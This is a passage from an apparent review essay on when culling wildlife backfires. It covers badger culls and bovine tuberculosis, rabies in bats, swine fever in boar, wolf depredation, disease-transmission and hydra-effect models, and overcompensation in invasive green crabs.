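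The change in overlap was clearer. In summer, badgers in groups neighbouring culled ones shared an average of 13 hectares with badgers from other groups, up from 7.5 before the cull. Overlap did not change significantly in the unculled area. Permanent moves remained rare. From 663 captures, Riordan and colleagues identified 12 moves between groups. Nine were in the culled area after culling and one was in the unculled area, although more than twice as many of the captures came from the culled area. All nine badgers moved into groups that had lost members. Carter and colleagues (2007), as summarised by Miguel and colleagues, found that some such disruption lasted for up to eight years.

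### Whether the movement spreads infection

The evidence that survivors mix more is much stronger than the evidence that their mixing spreads the disease. Riordan and colleagues found that the share of badgers testing positive rose from 5.2% to 15% in the culled area and slightly more, from 2.7% to 15.9%, in the unculled area. It also rose from 1% to 13.6% in the groups next to culled ones, and from one in 101 to eight in 76 among cubs in the culled area. These last two increases would look like a perturbation effect if infection hadn't also risen in the unculled area.

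None of the badgers that changed groups tested positive either, though the tests miss some infections. Riordan and colleagues acknowledge that they found no direct link between movement and disease. They suggest that stress may have weakened the survivors' immune systems and allowed dormant infections to develop. In that case, culling could increase infection even if no infected badger moved.

The trial provided much larger numbers, because vets examined the badgers that the teams killed. Infection in these badgers rose over successive proactive culls, and *Bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers in localized culling areas* (2009) concludes that localised culling probably raised it too. However, researchers could measure infection this way only where teams were killing badgers, so they had no unculled areas for comparison. They therefore couldn't separate the effect of culling from that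 of the foot-and-mouth epidemic. Vets did very little routine tuberculosis testing between February and November 2001, so infected cattle stayed on farms for longer and could have passed the disease to badgers in culled and unculled areas alike.

*Impacts of widespread badger culling on cattle tuberculosis* reports that infection in badgers was at first less common near the edges of the culling areas than deeper inside, but then rose more steeply near the edges. Badgers were probably moving in from neighbouring land. In *Effects of culling on spatial associations of Mycobacterium bovis infections*, Jenkins, Woodroffe and colleagues (2007) found that with repeated culls, infected badgers became less clustered and the locations of badger and cattle infections matched less closely. Cattle infections also became less clustered, both where culling was localised and just outside the widespread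 culls.

A general rise in infection wouldn't explain why the increase was steepest at the edges, though it might fill in the gaps between clusters. These findings concern where infection occurred, so they don't depend on whether analysts should compare counts or rates of herd breakdowns.

Some data from the first culls fit the chain badly. Badgers whose genes suggested they had come from another group were more likely to be infected, as the chain predicts, but infection was no more common in groups with larger ranges or more immigrants. Range size alone is a poor guide to how far disease will spread, perhaps because a badger with a large, settled range poses less risk than one wandering through its neighbours' territory after a cull.

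### Fewer badgers, each travelling further

A cull leaves fewer badgers, but each one visits more fields. Ham and colleagues calculated when these effects cancel out. If a cull leaves 30% of the badgers, the limit English policy aimed for, each survivor would have to visit 3.3 times as many fields to keep total contact with cattle the same. The badgers in Cornwall visited only 1.45 times as many. At that rate, total contact would fall by more than half.

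The trial's localised culls left about 75% of the badgers, so total contact with cattle would rise if contact per surviving badger increased by more than about 33%. A 45% increase in the number of fields each survivor visited would raise total contact by about 9%, but given the uncertainty in the 45%, the change could range from a 14% fall to a 35% rise.

This is probably the best explanation of how a small cull could do harm when a thorough one does good, and it works even if the share of infected badgers stays the same. It assumes that survivors of a small cull change their behaviour as much as survivors of a large one, but the bait-marking results suggest that they change it less. *Localised Badger Culling Increases Risk of Herd Breakdown* places the added risk on land near the targeted farms rather than on the farms themselves, as one would expect if wandering survivors were responsible.

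After culling in Cornwall, the probability that a badger would trespass on a neighbouring group's territory on a given night rose by a factor of 12 to 18, depending on the month. If encounters increase in proportion to trespassing and 30% of the badgers remain, each survivor would meet about four to five times as many badgers from neighbouring groups as before. The total number of such encounters would rise by only 7 to 62%, because there would be fewer badgers to trespass and fewer to meet.

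So a thorough cull could increase the share of badgers with tuberculosis and still protect cattle. With contact down by more than half, the infected share would have to more than double before cattle faced a greater risk than without the cull.

### Culls after which survivors stayed put

The scheme in County Down that killed only badgers testing positive showed no sign of making badgers range more widely. O'Hagan, Gordon and colleagues tracked 105 badgers over 21,200 collar-nights for *Effect of selective removal of badgers (Meles meles) on ranging behaviour* (2021). Home ranges did not differ significantly between the first year, when the teams killed no badgers, and the next three. The teams removed only 2 to 10% of the estimated population each year. In 2016 they removed 11 badgers, fewer than the 29 reported killed on local roads. The study had no untreated area for comparison.

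Allen (2022) also found no increase in ranging after small, selective removals, but members of the culled groups became less closely related to one another. This suggests that removal can change who lives in a group without making the survivors range more widely.

Widespread culls in the Republic of Ireland were a tougher test, because they killed a much larger share of the badgers. O'Hagan and colleagues cite findings that these culls caused no perturbation, and mention culling effort, group size and farm layout as possible reasons. But the bait-marking study in central Ireland did find larger ranges after culling. According to *Model of Selective and Non-Selective Management of Badgers (Meles meles)*, nobody has reported an increase in cattle tuberculosis around the culled areas there. Survivors can evidently range further without measurably harming cattle.

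Badger density may also matter. *Impact of test, vaccinate and remove protocol on home ranges* notes that the evidence for disruption comes from areas with many badgers, such as south-west England. Infection in badgers has risen under some culling strategies and fallen under others (Woodroffe 2008), and the intensive cull in Cumbria ended with no detectable infection.

### Foxes, bats and wild boar

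Other territorial animals can respond much as badgers do. When European countries culled foxes and raccoon dogs to control rabies, the survivors moved into the empty territories and fought over new boundaries, as Ham and colleagues describe. Fighting is particularly dangerous with rabies because bites transmit it. Vaccine hidden in bait later worked better than culling.

Vampire bats in Latin America also carry rabies, which they pass to livestock and people when they feed on blood. To cull them, workers catch a few bats, smear them with a poisonous paste and release them, and other bats die after grooming them. The method assumes that smaller colonies will have less rabies, but even in a large colony a bat can bite only a limited number of others. Streicker and colleagues (2012) tested the assumption in Peru and, as Miguel and colleagues report, found no relationship between the density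 of bats and the share that had been exposed to the virus.

Viana and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of culling vampire bats on the spatial spread and spillover of rabies virus*, studied a two-year cull over a large part of Peru that reduced the number of bats but not the number of rabies cases in livestock. By comparing virus genomes, they found that culling before the virus reached an area slowed its spread, while culling in response to an outbreak accelerated it. This is probably because survivors scatter to other roosts, which spreads rabies only if some of them are infected. Viana and colleagues inferred this movement from the genomes and did not track the bats, so the scattering is the least certain part of their argument. Even so, the difference between early and late culling is among the best evidence from animals other than badgers that a cull can spread disease.

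The Kitaka mine in Uganda is a more ambiguous case. After miners caught Marburg virus there in 2007, people tried to exterminate the mine's fruit bats. After a later outbreak among people in a nearby town, Amman and colleagues sampled the bats that had recolonised the mine by late 2012. Their paper, *Marburgvirus Resurgence in Kitaka Mine Bat Population after Extermination Attempts, Uganda* (2014), reports active infection in 13.3% of these bats, compared with 5.1% before the extermination attempt.

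But the new colony was at most 5% of the size of the old one, so even with the higher infection rate, it would have contained only about an eighth as many infected bats. Extermination therefore backfired in terms of the share of bats infected, but not the number. There was also no comparable mine where people had left the bats alone, and an influx of young bats with no immunity could explain the higher infection rate just as well as disrupted movement.

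Culling wild boar can backfire by removing immune animals. Miguel and colleagues describe culls against classical swine fever in which hunters killed mainly older boar, because these were easier to shoot. Many of the older boar had survived the disease and could no longer catch it. Killing them left a larger share of the population open to infection, even if none of the remaining boar moved.

But heavy culling of boar has also helped end outbreaks when the authorities closed off the area first. African swine fever, a different disease, appeared in wild boar in the Czech Republic in June 2017 and in Belgium in September 2018. Both countries initially restricted hunting so that infected animals would not scatter. They put up fences, searched for carcasses and then killed as many boar as they could. The Czech outbreak was over within a year, and Belgium regained its disease-free status by the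 end of 2020.

Culling was only one reason the campaigns succeeded. The virus kills most of the boar it infects, and removing carcasses eliminates a major source of infection. Both campaigns did kill boar, but they reduced the risk of perturbation by containing the animals before disturbing them, which the badger teams in England could not do.

### Wolves and livestock

Culling might also increase direct harm by disrupting social groups. In *Effects of Wolf Mortality on Livestock Depredations*, Wielgus and Peebles (2014) examined 25 years of records from Idaho, Montana and Wyoming. For each additional wolf killed, the odds of attacks the following year rose by about 4% for sheep and 5 to 6% for cattle. Losses fell only when people killed more than about a quarter of the wolves each year. Wielgus and Peebles proposed that killing breeding wolves breaks up packs and leaves more breeding pairs,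 which need more food for their pups.

Other researchers soon reached the opposite conclusion from the same records. Poudyal, Baral and Asah (2016), in *Wolf Lethal Control and Livestock Depredations*, changed the model's specification and found that killing more wolves was followed by fewer attacks the next year. Kompaniyets and Evans (2017), in *Modeling the Relationship between Wolf Control and Cattle Depredation*, also concluded that the original model was badly specified, partly because it didn't properly account for change over time. Wolves were recolonising all three states during this period, so the numbers of wolves, wolves killed and attacks on livestock tended to rise together.

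As with the badger trial, the result changed with the statistical model, but the wolf evidence is weaker because nobody chose at random where to kill wolves. State agencies kill wolves largely in response to attacks on livestock, so places with worsening attacks will tend to have more culling even if culling works. Changing the model doesn't fully solve this problem, so the wolf records are not good evidence that partial removal backfires.

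### How often culling backfires

The closest thing to a count of outcomes across studies is a review by Miguel and colleagues, which lists 14 examples of culling and marks their results as beneficial or detrimental. Seven have only beneficial results, four have both, and three have only detrimental ones.

Even this overstates how often culling backfired, because the review also marks culls as "detrimental" when they merely failed, such as the American programme that killed only infected deer. Removing diseased Tasmanian devils may have backfired, because several signs of the disease's impact, including lower adult survival, appeared sooner in the culled area than in the unculled one. But there was only one area of each kind, so the difference could easily have another cause. Of the three, only reactive badger culling in Britain clearly backfired, provided the trial's interim result is right.

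Culling clearly backfired in only one of the 14 examples, which suggests that backfire is unusual. But we can't estimate the true rate from these examples, because the reviewers chose them to illustrate different strategies and 13 of them concern bovine tuberculosis. Many of the studies also had no comparison area, which probably makes culling look better than it is. Authorities tend to start culling when a disease is unusually bad, and a better year often follows an unusually bad one even without a cull.

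Selective reporting could distort the record in either direction. Agencies have good reason to publicise culls that seemed to work. Researchers find a cull that makes a disease worse more interesting than one that does nothing, and it is probably easier to publish. Selective reporting can also happen within a single paper. In their abstract, Riordan and colleagues report the 43.5% increase in home ranges without saying that it applies only to summer, and they omit the fall in the average across seasons. Ham and colleagues state in their table that the figure is for summer, but they also omit the fall.

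The badger evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Woodroffe and Donnelly co-wrote most of the English studies of badger ranging and infection discussed here, and much of the data comes from one trial. This is no reason to think the findings are wrong, and the trial was far better designed than most, but the papers based on it are not independent tests of whether culling spreads disease.

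## A model of when culling raises infection

Field studies show that survivors of a cull travel further and mix more, but they rarely show how much extra infection results. A mathematical model can calculate how much transmission would have to rise before a cull did more harm than good.

Barlow (1996) re-examined simple models of wildlife disease in *The ecology of wildlife disease control* and concluded that they tend to rank culling above vaccination, and vaccination above sterilisation. The 2014 model by Prentice and colleagues is also simple, but it allows culling to increase transmission among the survivors.

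### The model

The model divides a population, N, into healthy animals, S, and infected animals, I. It measures all three as shares of the carrying capacity, the population size at which crowding stops births altogether. All animals are born healthy, and infected animals never recover. Cullers kill healthy and infected animals at the same rate. In symbols:

dS/dt = N(1 − N) − (d + p)S − (β + kp)SI

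dI/dt = (β + kp)SI − (d + e + p)I

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the numbers of healthy and infected animals change. N(1 − N) is the birth rate, which falls as the population gets crowded. Animals die naturally at rate d, and the disease kills infected ones at an extra rate e. β sets how fast the disease spreads without culling.

In the model, p is the removal rate and k is how much each unit of removal raises transmission for any reason, including more contact, more fighting, or stress that makes animals easier to infect. The model measures time relative to the animals' maximum breeding rate. If that rate is one birth per animal per year, p = 0.1 means that cullers kill roughly 10% of the animals a year.

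At the moment culling begins, it removes infected animals at rate pI and causes new infections at rate kpSI. Infection therefore rises at first if kS is greater than 1. In the long run the population also shrinks, which leaves fewer animals to infect. If the disease itself kills no animals (e = 0), the numbers settle at:

N* = 1 − d − p

S* = (d + p)/(β + kp)

I* = 1 − d − p − (d + p)/(β + kp)

Adding the two equations and setting the total change to zero gives the first line, and setting dI/dt to zero gives the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives the third. If the result is negative, the disease dies out.

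### A worked example

Suppose that d = 0.2, β = 0.4 and e = 0. The table shows where the population settles under different culls.

| Removal rate, p | Response, k | Transmission, β + kp | Population, N* | Infected, I* | Compared with no cull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.300 | – |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | Disease dies out |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.271 | Slightly less infection |
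| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.300 | No change |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.367 | Backfire |
| 0.22 | 5 | 1.50 | 0.58 | 0.300 | No change |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.150 | Half the infection |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3.40 | 0.20 | 0 | Disease dies out |

Without culling, the population settles at 80% of the carrying capacity, and three animals in eight are infected. A newly infected animal in an otherwise healthy population would infect 1.6 others on average. Culling at p = 0.1 with no response reduces this to 0.93, because there are fewer animals to infect and each infected animal has less time to infect them. Since 0.93 is less than one, the disease dies out, as it does at any removal rate above about 0.086.

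With k = 5, the same cull raises the reproduction number to 2.1. The infected level settles at 0.367 instead of 0.30, even though the population is smaller, so more than half of the remaining animals are infected. This is close to the worst result for this value of k, which occurs at a removal rate of about 0.075. Culling lowers infection only once p exceeds 0.22, and eliminates the disease only above about 0.56, when less than a third of the original population remains.

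At a removal rate of p = 0.1, culling increases the number of infected animals only if k exceeds 3.5. This is a demanding condition, because transmission must almost double in response to a cull that shrinks the population by only an eighth. A much weaker response is enough to prevent the cull from eliminating the disease. If k is between about 0.29 and 3.5, the disease persists, but fewer animals are infected than without culling.

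### How strong the response must be

Comparing the infected level with and without culling gives two equivalent conditions for a lasting backfire, when e = 0 and the disease would persist without culling:

k > β(1 + β)/(d − pβ)

p < d/β − (1 + β)/k

Culling causes a lasting increase in infection only if the response is strong enough and the removal weak enough. In the example, no removal rate causes a lasting increase if k is below 2.8. However strong the response, infection cannot increase once p reaches d/β, which is 0.5 here, because the whole surviving population is then no larger than the number of animals infected before the cull.

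Culling does the most harm where the disease is rare, because there are more healthy animals left to infect. With p = 0.1 and k = 5 as before, a disease with β = 0.25 just fails to persist without culling, and the cull raises the infected level from zero to 0.30. At β = 0.5, half of the animals are infected before the cull, and culling makes no difference. At higher values of β, it reduces infection. The same cull could therefore reduce a widespread disease but make a rare one worse, even if the animals respond to it in the same way.

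Culling can also sustain a disease that would otherwise fade. If β is 0.2, an infection dies out without culling. But at p = 0.1 it persists if k exceeds about 2.3, and with k = 5 it settles at 0.27, or nearly two-fifths of the surviving animals. The infection would die out if the culling stopped, but managers who saw it persist might conclude that they needed to keep culling.

A temporary rise requires a weaker response than a lasting one. If the disease is already at its normal level, infection rises at first whenever k exceeds β/(d + e), which is 2 in the example. With k = 3, infection rises when culling starts but eventually settles at 0.271, below where it began. For a disease that has only just arrived, the threshold for an early rise is lower, about 1.25. An early increase is therefore weak evidence that continued culling would do harm, which is another reason for caution about the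 interim result that ended reactive culling in the British trial.

Prentice and colleagues also ran the model with a disease that kills its hosts, and the results were broadly similar.

### What nobody knows about k

Researchers have rarely measured k in real animals, which makes these thresholds less useful. The tracking studies in Cornwall and elsewhere measured movement, but k describes transmission. A badger that crosses into a neighbour's territory ten times as often does not necessarily infect ten times as many badgers, because much of the transmission may happen inside its own group. Prentice and colleagues suggest that many wildlife diseases are sensitive to these effects. Their equations show this is possible, but finding out how many species are over the threshold would require estimates of k.

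The model also assumes that transmission rises linearly with the removal rate, that the rise is immediate, and that it stays constant while culling continues. Linearity is probably reasonable for light culls but not for heavy ones. In the last row of the table, it makes transmission eight and a half times its normal rate. If transmission could never exceed 0.9, the level it reaches at p = 0.1, culling would lower infection once p exceeded about 0.13 rather than 0.22, and would eliminate the disease at about 0.27 rather than 0.56. If real responses level off like this, the model underestimates how effective heavy culling is.

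The response could also be larger than a linear relationship predicts at very low removal rates. If killing one or two members of a group disrupts it as much as killing half of them, even a tiny cull would bring most of the harm and almost none of the benefit. *Model of Selective and Non-Selective Management of Badgers (Meles meles)* notes that nobody knew whether a minimum number of badgers must be removed before their social groups break down.

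Like the usual argument for culling, the model assumes that disease spreads faster where animals live more densely. *Harvest strategies for the elimination of low prevalence wildlife diseases* explains that hunting can still reduce a disease whose spread hardly depends on density, but that this is far harder.

### Extra transmission from movement alone

Prentice and colleagues also built a spatial version that doesn't need k. It places animals in groups of up to about 20 on a grid of sites. Infection passes only between members of the same group, so it can reach a new site only if an infected animal moves there. Animals can move to a neighbouring site only if that site's population has fallen below 70% of its normal size. In an undisturbed population most sites are full, so few animals move and the disease stays in patches. Culling makes room at some sites, so animals move in from neighbouring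 sites, and some of them are infected.

Transmission rises because movement brings infected animals into contact with more healthy ones. Suppose two sites have 20 animals each, and ten of the 40 are infected. If all ten are at one site, they can infect only the ten healthy animals there, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible pairs of an infected and a healthy animal. If five of the infected animals swap places with healthy ones from the other site, each site has 5 × 15 = 75 such pairs, or 150 altogether. Movement has increased the opportunities for infection by half, although no animal has become more infectious or more sociable.

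In one set of simulations, a fifth of the sites started with a single infected animal. Cullers later targeted a randomly chosen fifth of the sites each year for 20 years. The number of infected animals fell and then rose. Infected sites typically had fewer infected animals than before, but more sites were infected. When culling stopped, the groups grew back, infection at each site returned to its usual level, and the total number of infected animals increased rapidly.

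Transmission rose with the number of sites the cullers targeted, and for small culls the relationship was almost linear. This supports the kp term in the simpler model. But the rise built up over time, and that model assumes it is immediate.

The extra transmission emerges from the simulation, but it depends on the assumption that full sites keep newcomers out. In his doctoral thesis, *The perturbation effect in wildlife systems*, Prentice (2012) also let animals move regardless of how full the neighbouring site was. Culling then did not increase the disease under any of the settings he tried. When he made the barrier gradual, so that movement became steadily easier as a site emptied, the increase was much weaker, because animals were already moving a lot before the cull.

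Most of the increases in the spatial model were also temporary. With the settings Prentice and colleagues mainly used, infection slowly spread to new sites even without culling, so the cull mostly sped up the existing spread. A lasting increase appeared only within a very narrow range of settings. The spatial model is therefore good evidence that movement can spread disease after a cull, but weaker evidence that infection stays higher permanently.

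Prentice also simulated intensive culling in a central block of sites with no culling around it, much like the proactive areas of the British trial. Culling had little effect outside the block if animals rarely moved, but if they moved readily, animals from outside filled the emptied sites and infection spread among the groups just beyond the edge. At even higher rates of movement, infection increased further out. The simulation shows how an increase outside a culling area could arise, but not whether the disputed increase in the trial was real.

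### Backfire without any change in behaviour

Culling can raise the share of animals infected even if the survivors behave as before. *Transmission Heterogeneity and Control Strategies for Infectious Disease Emergence* (Bolzoni, Real and De Leo, 2007) modelled classical swine fever in wild boar, with young and adult animals in separate groups. In the model, the disease usually kills young boar, while infected adults recover and become immune for life. The disease also spreads more easily among adults than among the young, because males roam widely in the mating season. Hunters shoot only adults and nearly grown animals.

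When transmission was the same at all ages, more culling always reduced the infected share. When adults transmitted the disease much more than the young did, the infected share rose with light culling and fell only with heavy culling. Hunters were removing immune adults, as in the real culls against swine fever. In the swine fever example, they had to remove at least 22.5% of the boar to do better than not culling. Culling raised the infected share only when the disease spread easily and the difference in transmission between the ages was large.

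Whether this counts as backfire depends on the measure. Prentice and colleagues count infected animals, whereas the main result of Bolzoni and colleagues is about the infected share of a shrinking population. Bolzoni and colleagues say that more culling lowers the risk to farm animals if that risk depends on the number of infected boar, but can raise it substantially if it depends on the share. Elsewhere they suggest that moderate hunting might increase the number as well, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim, so the rise in the share is the safer conclusion.

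Bolzoni and colleagues compare their result with a model by Choisy and Rohani that has no age groups and removes boar at random. Moderate culling also increases the infected share in that model, but there the increase happens because survivors breed faster and produce more young that can catch the disease. The pattern is more credible because two different models produce it, though neither study tests it against data from a real cull.

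Prentice found that culling can also raise infection without changing the animals' behaviour. If infected mothers pass the disease to their young, a cull that kills only healthy animals can increase infection, because births rise to replace the dead and some newborns are infected. In the same model, a cull that killed healthy and infected animals at equal rates never caused a lasting increase. A real cull could kill mostly healthy animals if sick ones are harder to catch, for instance because they behave unusually and avoid traps.

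### When a cull succeeds

Prentice, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *When to kill a cull*, used the spatial model to study how managers could keep culling from backfiring. They chose settings to resemble badgers with tuberculosis and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. One simulated cull targeted every group for ten years. It reduced the population to about half its original size in the first year and to about 30% after three years. The number of infected groups rose at first and then fell, and by the end there was less disease than at the start.

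The same cull backfired if it stopped after three years. At that point there were few infected animals, so a survey would have suggested success, but more groups were infected than before. As the groups grew back, infection settled above its original level. An early count can therefore mislead in either direction, depending on whether researchers count infected animals or infected groups.

Spreading the culling evenly mattered as much as continuing it. When the cullers put the same overall effort into a small share of the groups, disease rose dramatically during and after the cull. At low effort, targeting between 20% and 50% of the groups was the worst strategy. It emptied enough territory to draw in animals from all around, but didn't kill enough animals to eliminate the disease from the targeted groups. In his thesis, Prentice also varied how often cullers switched to a new set of groups,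 and found that switching about once a year spread the disease most.

Prentice, Fox and colleagues use "Goldilocks zone" for the range of culls that reduce disease without wiping out the host. The zone is wider if the disease kills many of its hosts, since infected animals then die off faster, and narrow if even light culling makes animals move. If animals move a lot before the cull, every strategy can reduce disease, because infection is already everywhere and culling can't spread it further.

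These results fit the Irish badger culls, which lasted five years and were refused access by landowners to only 0.42% of setts. They fit England's first licensed culls less well. Prentice, Fox and colleagues note that the pilot culls in Somerset and Gloucestershire removed less than 48% and 39% of the badgers, against a target of 70%, and warn that such low removal is unlikely to control disease. Yet herd breakdowns later fell in both areas. Better cattle testing may explain some of that fall, and the culls continued for several years. The successful cull in the model also removed only about half of the animals in its first year, which is close to the Somerset figure.

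The model's numbers shouldn't be used as targets for real culls. Its badger groups average 18 animals, whereas *Model of Selective and Non-Selective Management of Badgers (Meles meles)* uses 6.7 for south-west England. Infection dies out by chance more easily in smaller groups, so a real cull could be more likely to succeed than the model predicts.

*Controlling disease outbreaks in wildlife using limited culling* simulates swine fever arriving among wild pigs in Australia, and its results point to a similar trade-off between the share of herds culled and the width of the culling zone. Shooting 60% of herds from the air contained and eradicated the disease in every run if the zone was at least about 30 kilometres wide. With 80% of herds culled, 20 kilometres was enough, but with only 20% culled the zone had to be 100 kilometres wide. Culling only some herds can therefore stop an outbreak,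 but culling too few in a small zone lets the disease escape.

These models also imply several of the conditions for success that Miguel and colleagues list: limiting immigration after the cull, removing infectious animals first, and leaving immune ones alive.

### Simulations of selective removal

Killing only infected badgers should avoid much of the problem, because it removes the source of infection and leaves most of each group intact. *Model of Selective and Non-Selective Management of Badgers (Meles meles)* compares this approach with ordinary culling and with vaccination over five years. The selective version follows the County Down procedure, in which teams also vaccinate badgers that test negative. In simulations of south-west England, selective management killed an average of 160 badgers, compared with 982 under ordinary culling. In Northern Ireland, it killed 82, compared with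 488, so it killed about 83% fewer in both regions.

The effect of selective culling on cattle depended almost entirely on how the surviving badgers responded. If the removals caused no perturbation, selective culling generally reduced herd breakdowns more than ordinary culling did. If they caused as much perturbation as ordinary culling, selective culling was usually the worst option and brought no benefit for cattle over the whole simulated area. It disrupted the badgers as much as a large cull but left most of them alive to spread the disease.

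The modellers had no direct measurement of perturbation, so they adjusted its strength until the simulated herd breakdowns matched those in the British trial. In the best match, perturbation lasted 12 months and reached two territories beyond the culled groups. During that time, badgers infected members of other groups as readily as members of their own, and infected cattle in neighbouring herds at 30% of the rate for herds in their own territory. The simulation was fitted to the trial, so it isn't independent evidence that perturbation harms cattle. If the trial's original analysis exaggerated the increase in breakdowns outside the culling areas, the simulated perturbation is also too strong.

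Badgers in the real County Down scheme showed no sign of ranging more widely, so the simulation without perturbation is probably the better guide to what happened there. Infection among those badgers fell, but the simulation predicts fewer infected badgers inside the treated area with or without perturbation, so the fall doesn't show which version fits better.

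## How culled populations breed back and refill

A cull can end with more animals than there were at the start, even where no disease is involved. The survivors may breed faster than the cullers can kill them, or animals from outside may move in.

### Compensation and overcompensation

Animals in a crowded population compete for food and space, so each one raises fewer young and is more likely to die. Ecologists call this density dependence. It limits population growth, but it also helps populations recover from a cull, because the survivors eat better, breed more and lose fewer of their young.

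Compensation is a recovery that makes up for some or all of the animals removed. *Consequences of Culling in Deterministic ODE Predator-Prey Models* (Mickens, Harlemon and Oyedeji, 2018) showed that in the standard models predators return to their old numbers after a one-off cull. Killing a share of the animals every year works like a permanently higher death rate, and in the disease model by Prentice and colleagues it always left a smaller population.

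In overcompensation, the survivors of a cull more than replace the dead. For this to happen, the survivors together must raise more young than the larger population did, not just more young each. Whether they can depends largely on how the young compete. Suppose a pond has enough food to raise 60 tadpoles, and 100 hatch. If the strongest 60 eat their fill and the other 40 starve, halving the number that hatch leaves 50 survivors instead of 60. But if all 100 share the food equally, which ecologists call scramble competition, each gets only 60% of what it needs and most may die, whereas 50 tadpoles would all have enough. Cannibalism can also lead to overcompensation, because fewer adults eat fewer young.

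The increase often appears in only one age group. *When less is more* (Schröder, van Leeuwen and Cameron, 2014) reviews experiments from the 1950s in which A. J. Nicholson limited food for either adult or juvenile blowflies. When the adults were short of food, removing 90% of them every day led to more juveniles. When the juveniles were short of food, removing half of them every day led to more adults. The total number of flies fell in both cases. Ecologists call this overcompensation too, but culling backfires only if the age group that increased is the one that does the damage.

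### The hydra effect

A hydra effect is a rise in a population's average size caused by a rise in its death rate. The ecologist Peter Abrams and his co-authors named it after the mythical serpent that grew two heads for each one cut off, and Abrams reviewed the theory in 2009. The simplest example uses a model that the fisheries biologist William Ricker published in 1954. Liz and Hilker (2014), in *Harvesting and Dynamics in Some One-Dimensional Population Models*, analyse a version with removal every year before breeding:

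next count = *s* × *x* × e^(*r*(1 − *s* × *x*))

Here *x* is the count just before removal, measured against an unculled population of 1, and *s* is the share that survives removal. When there is almost no competition, each breeder leaves e^*r* surviving offspring, where *r* is the growth rate. That is about six if *r* is 1.8. All adults die after breeding, as in many insects and some fish.

If a cull removes half of a previously unculled population of 100 animals with *r* = 1.8, the 50 survivors face much less competition and produce about 2.5 offspring each, so the next count is 123. Removing half again leaves about 61 breeders, which are a little more crowded and produce two offspring each, bringing the count back to 123.

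The count stops changing when each breeder leaves exactly 1/*s* offspring, just enough to replace both itself and the animals removed. Setting e^(*r*(1 − *s* × *x*)) equal to 1/*s* and taking logarithms gives:

settled count = (1/*s*)(1 + ln *s* / *r*)

| Removed each year | Count just before removal | Count just after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 112 | 84 |
| 50% | 123 | 61 |
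| 55% | 124 | 56 |
| 75% | 92 | 23 |
| 80% | 53 | 11 |
| 84% | 0 | 0 |

Light removal raises the count before each cull, and the increase is largest when cullers remove about 55% of the animals. They have to remove more than about 73% to bring that count below its original level, and about 83% to wipe the population out. A cull that seems to have achieved nothing can therefore be only about ten percentage points short of causing extinction. This small gap is useful for pest control but dangerous for a fishery. In The Varsity's *His math models may help fix fisheries* (2005), Abrams said the limit tends to arrive abruptly, "without the warning provided by a diminishing population".

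The effect depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 1 or less, a breeder leaves at most about 2.7 surviving offspring even without competition, and any removal lowers the count. If *r* is 5, each breeder could leave about 150, and the average count rises as culling increases, until cullers remove 98% of the animals each year. They would have to remove more than 99% each year to cause extinction. A hydra effect is therefore more likely in animals that lay huge numbers of eggs than in slow breeders.

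### When to count

The count just after removal falls at every removal rate, even when the count just before removal rises. Two teams could accurately survey the same population, one in the week before the annual cull and the other in the week after, and disagree about whether culling had backfired. Hilker and Liz, in *Harvesting, census timing and "hidden" hydra effects*, show that a hydra effect can occur even when removal follows breeding, contrary to what ecologists had commonly believed. The effect can go unnoticed if nobody counts at the right time of year.

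The better time to count is when the animals do their damage. Removing half of them each year could increase the damage if they strip crops in the months before the cull, but it helps if breeding adults do most of the damage after the cull. If the harm continues all year, a single annual survey can't show whether culling reduces it.

When the animals die matters, as well as when they are counted. Removing young animals before they compete for food leaves more for the others, but removing them afterwards wastes the food they have eaten. According to Liz (2019), McIntire and Juliano found strong experimental evidence that the timing of deaths contributes to the hydra effect in mosquitoes.

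Removal can also increase a population by helping its food supply. When predators have eaten their prey down to very low numbers, killing some of the predators may let the prey recover to a level at which it multiplies faster and can feed more predators. In other models, removal dampens a cycle of boom and bust, which can raise the average population even if the peaks are lower. Schröder and colleagues point out that these mechanisms need food that reproduces. Most laboratory experiments supply food at a fixed rate instead, so the shortage of laboratory examples is only weak evidence against the mechanisms.

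### Green crabs in a Californian lagoon

The best field evidence for overcompensation comes from an attempt to eradicate European green crabs, an invasive predator, from Seadrift Lagoon in California. Washington Sea Grant describes the lagoon as a 40-acre artificial seawater pond. Grosholz, Ashton and colleagues (2021), in *Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect, and the failure to eradicate*, report that trapping cut the population from about 125,000 crabs in 2009 to fewer than 10,000 in 2013. A year later there were about 300,000, most of them juveniles. The team made most of its annual estimates by marking 5,000 to 10,000 crabs and counting how many were trapped again.

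Grosholz and colleagues attribute the surge to cannibalism. Their traps caught mainly adults, and adult green crabs eat young ones. In tank experiments, the researchers kept one larger crab with five juveniles for 48 hours and repeated this 81 times. An adult 4.75 times as wide as a juvenile had a 50% chance of eating it, and at 8.25 times the chance was 90%. Juveniles of similar size rarely ate each other, which explains why cannibalism didn't wipe out the huge generation of 2014.

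Better breeding probably played a smaller part. An unusually high share of females carried eggs in 2013, but the share was nearly as high in 2011 and no surge followed. Females were also far scarcer than before the trapping, so they probably produced fewer larvae in total, but more of the larvae survived.

The team also surveyed four nearby bays where nobody was removing crabs, and none had a surge in 2014. Earlier reports of overcompensation in wild fish, including pikeperch in England, brook trout in Idaho and tilapia in Australia, had no such comparison. The bays rule out a regional cause, such as a warm year along the whole coast. They are weaker evidence against causes specific to the lagoon, which has only a limited connection to the sea and had more crabs than the bays even before trapping began. Because only one site was trapped, the case for cannibalism as the explanation depends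 on the tank experiments and the pattern from year to year.

The relationship between adults and the next year's juveniles is fairly strong. In the curve that Grosholz and colleagues fitted to their catches, the number of juveniles halved for every 4,600 or so additional adults caught the year before. But the curve must fail at very low adult numbers, because it predicts the most juveniles when there are no adults to produce them. It therefore can't be used to estimate how far the team would have had to reduce the crabs to prevent a surge.

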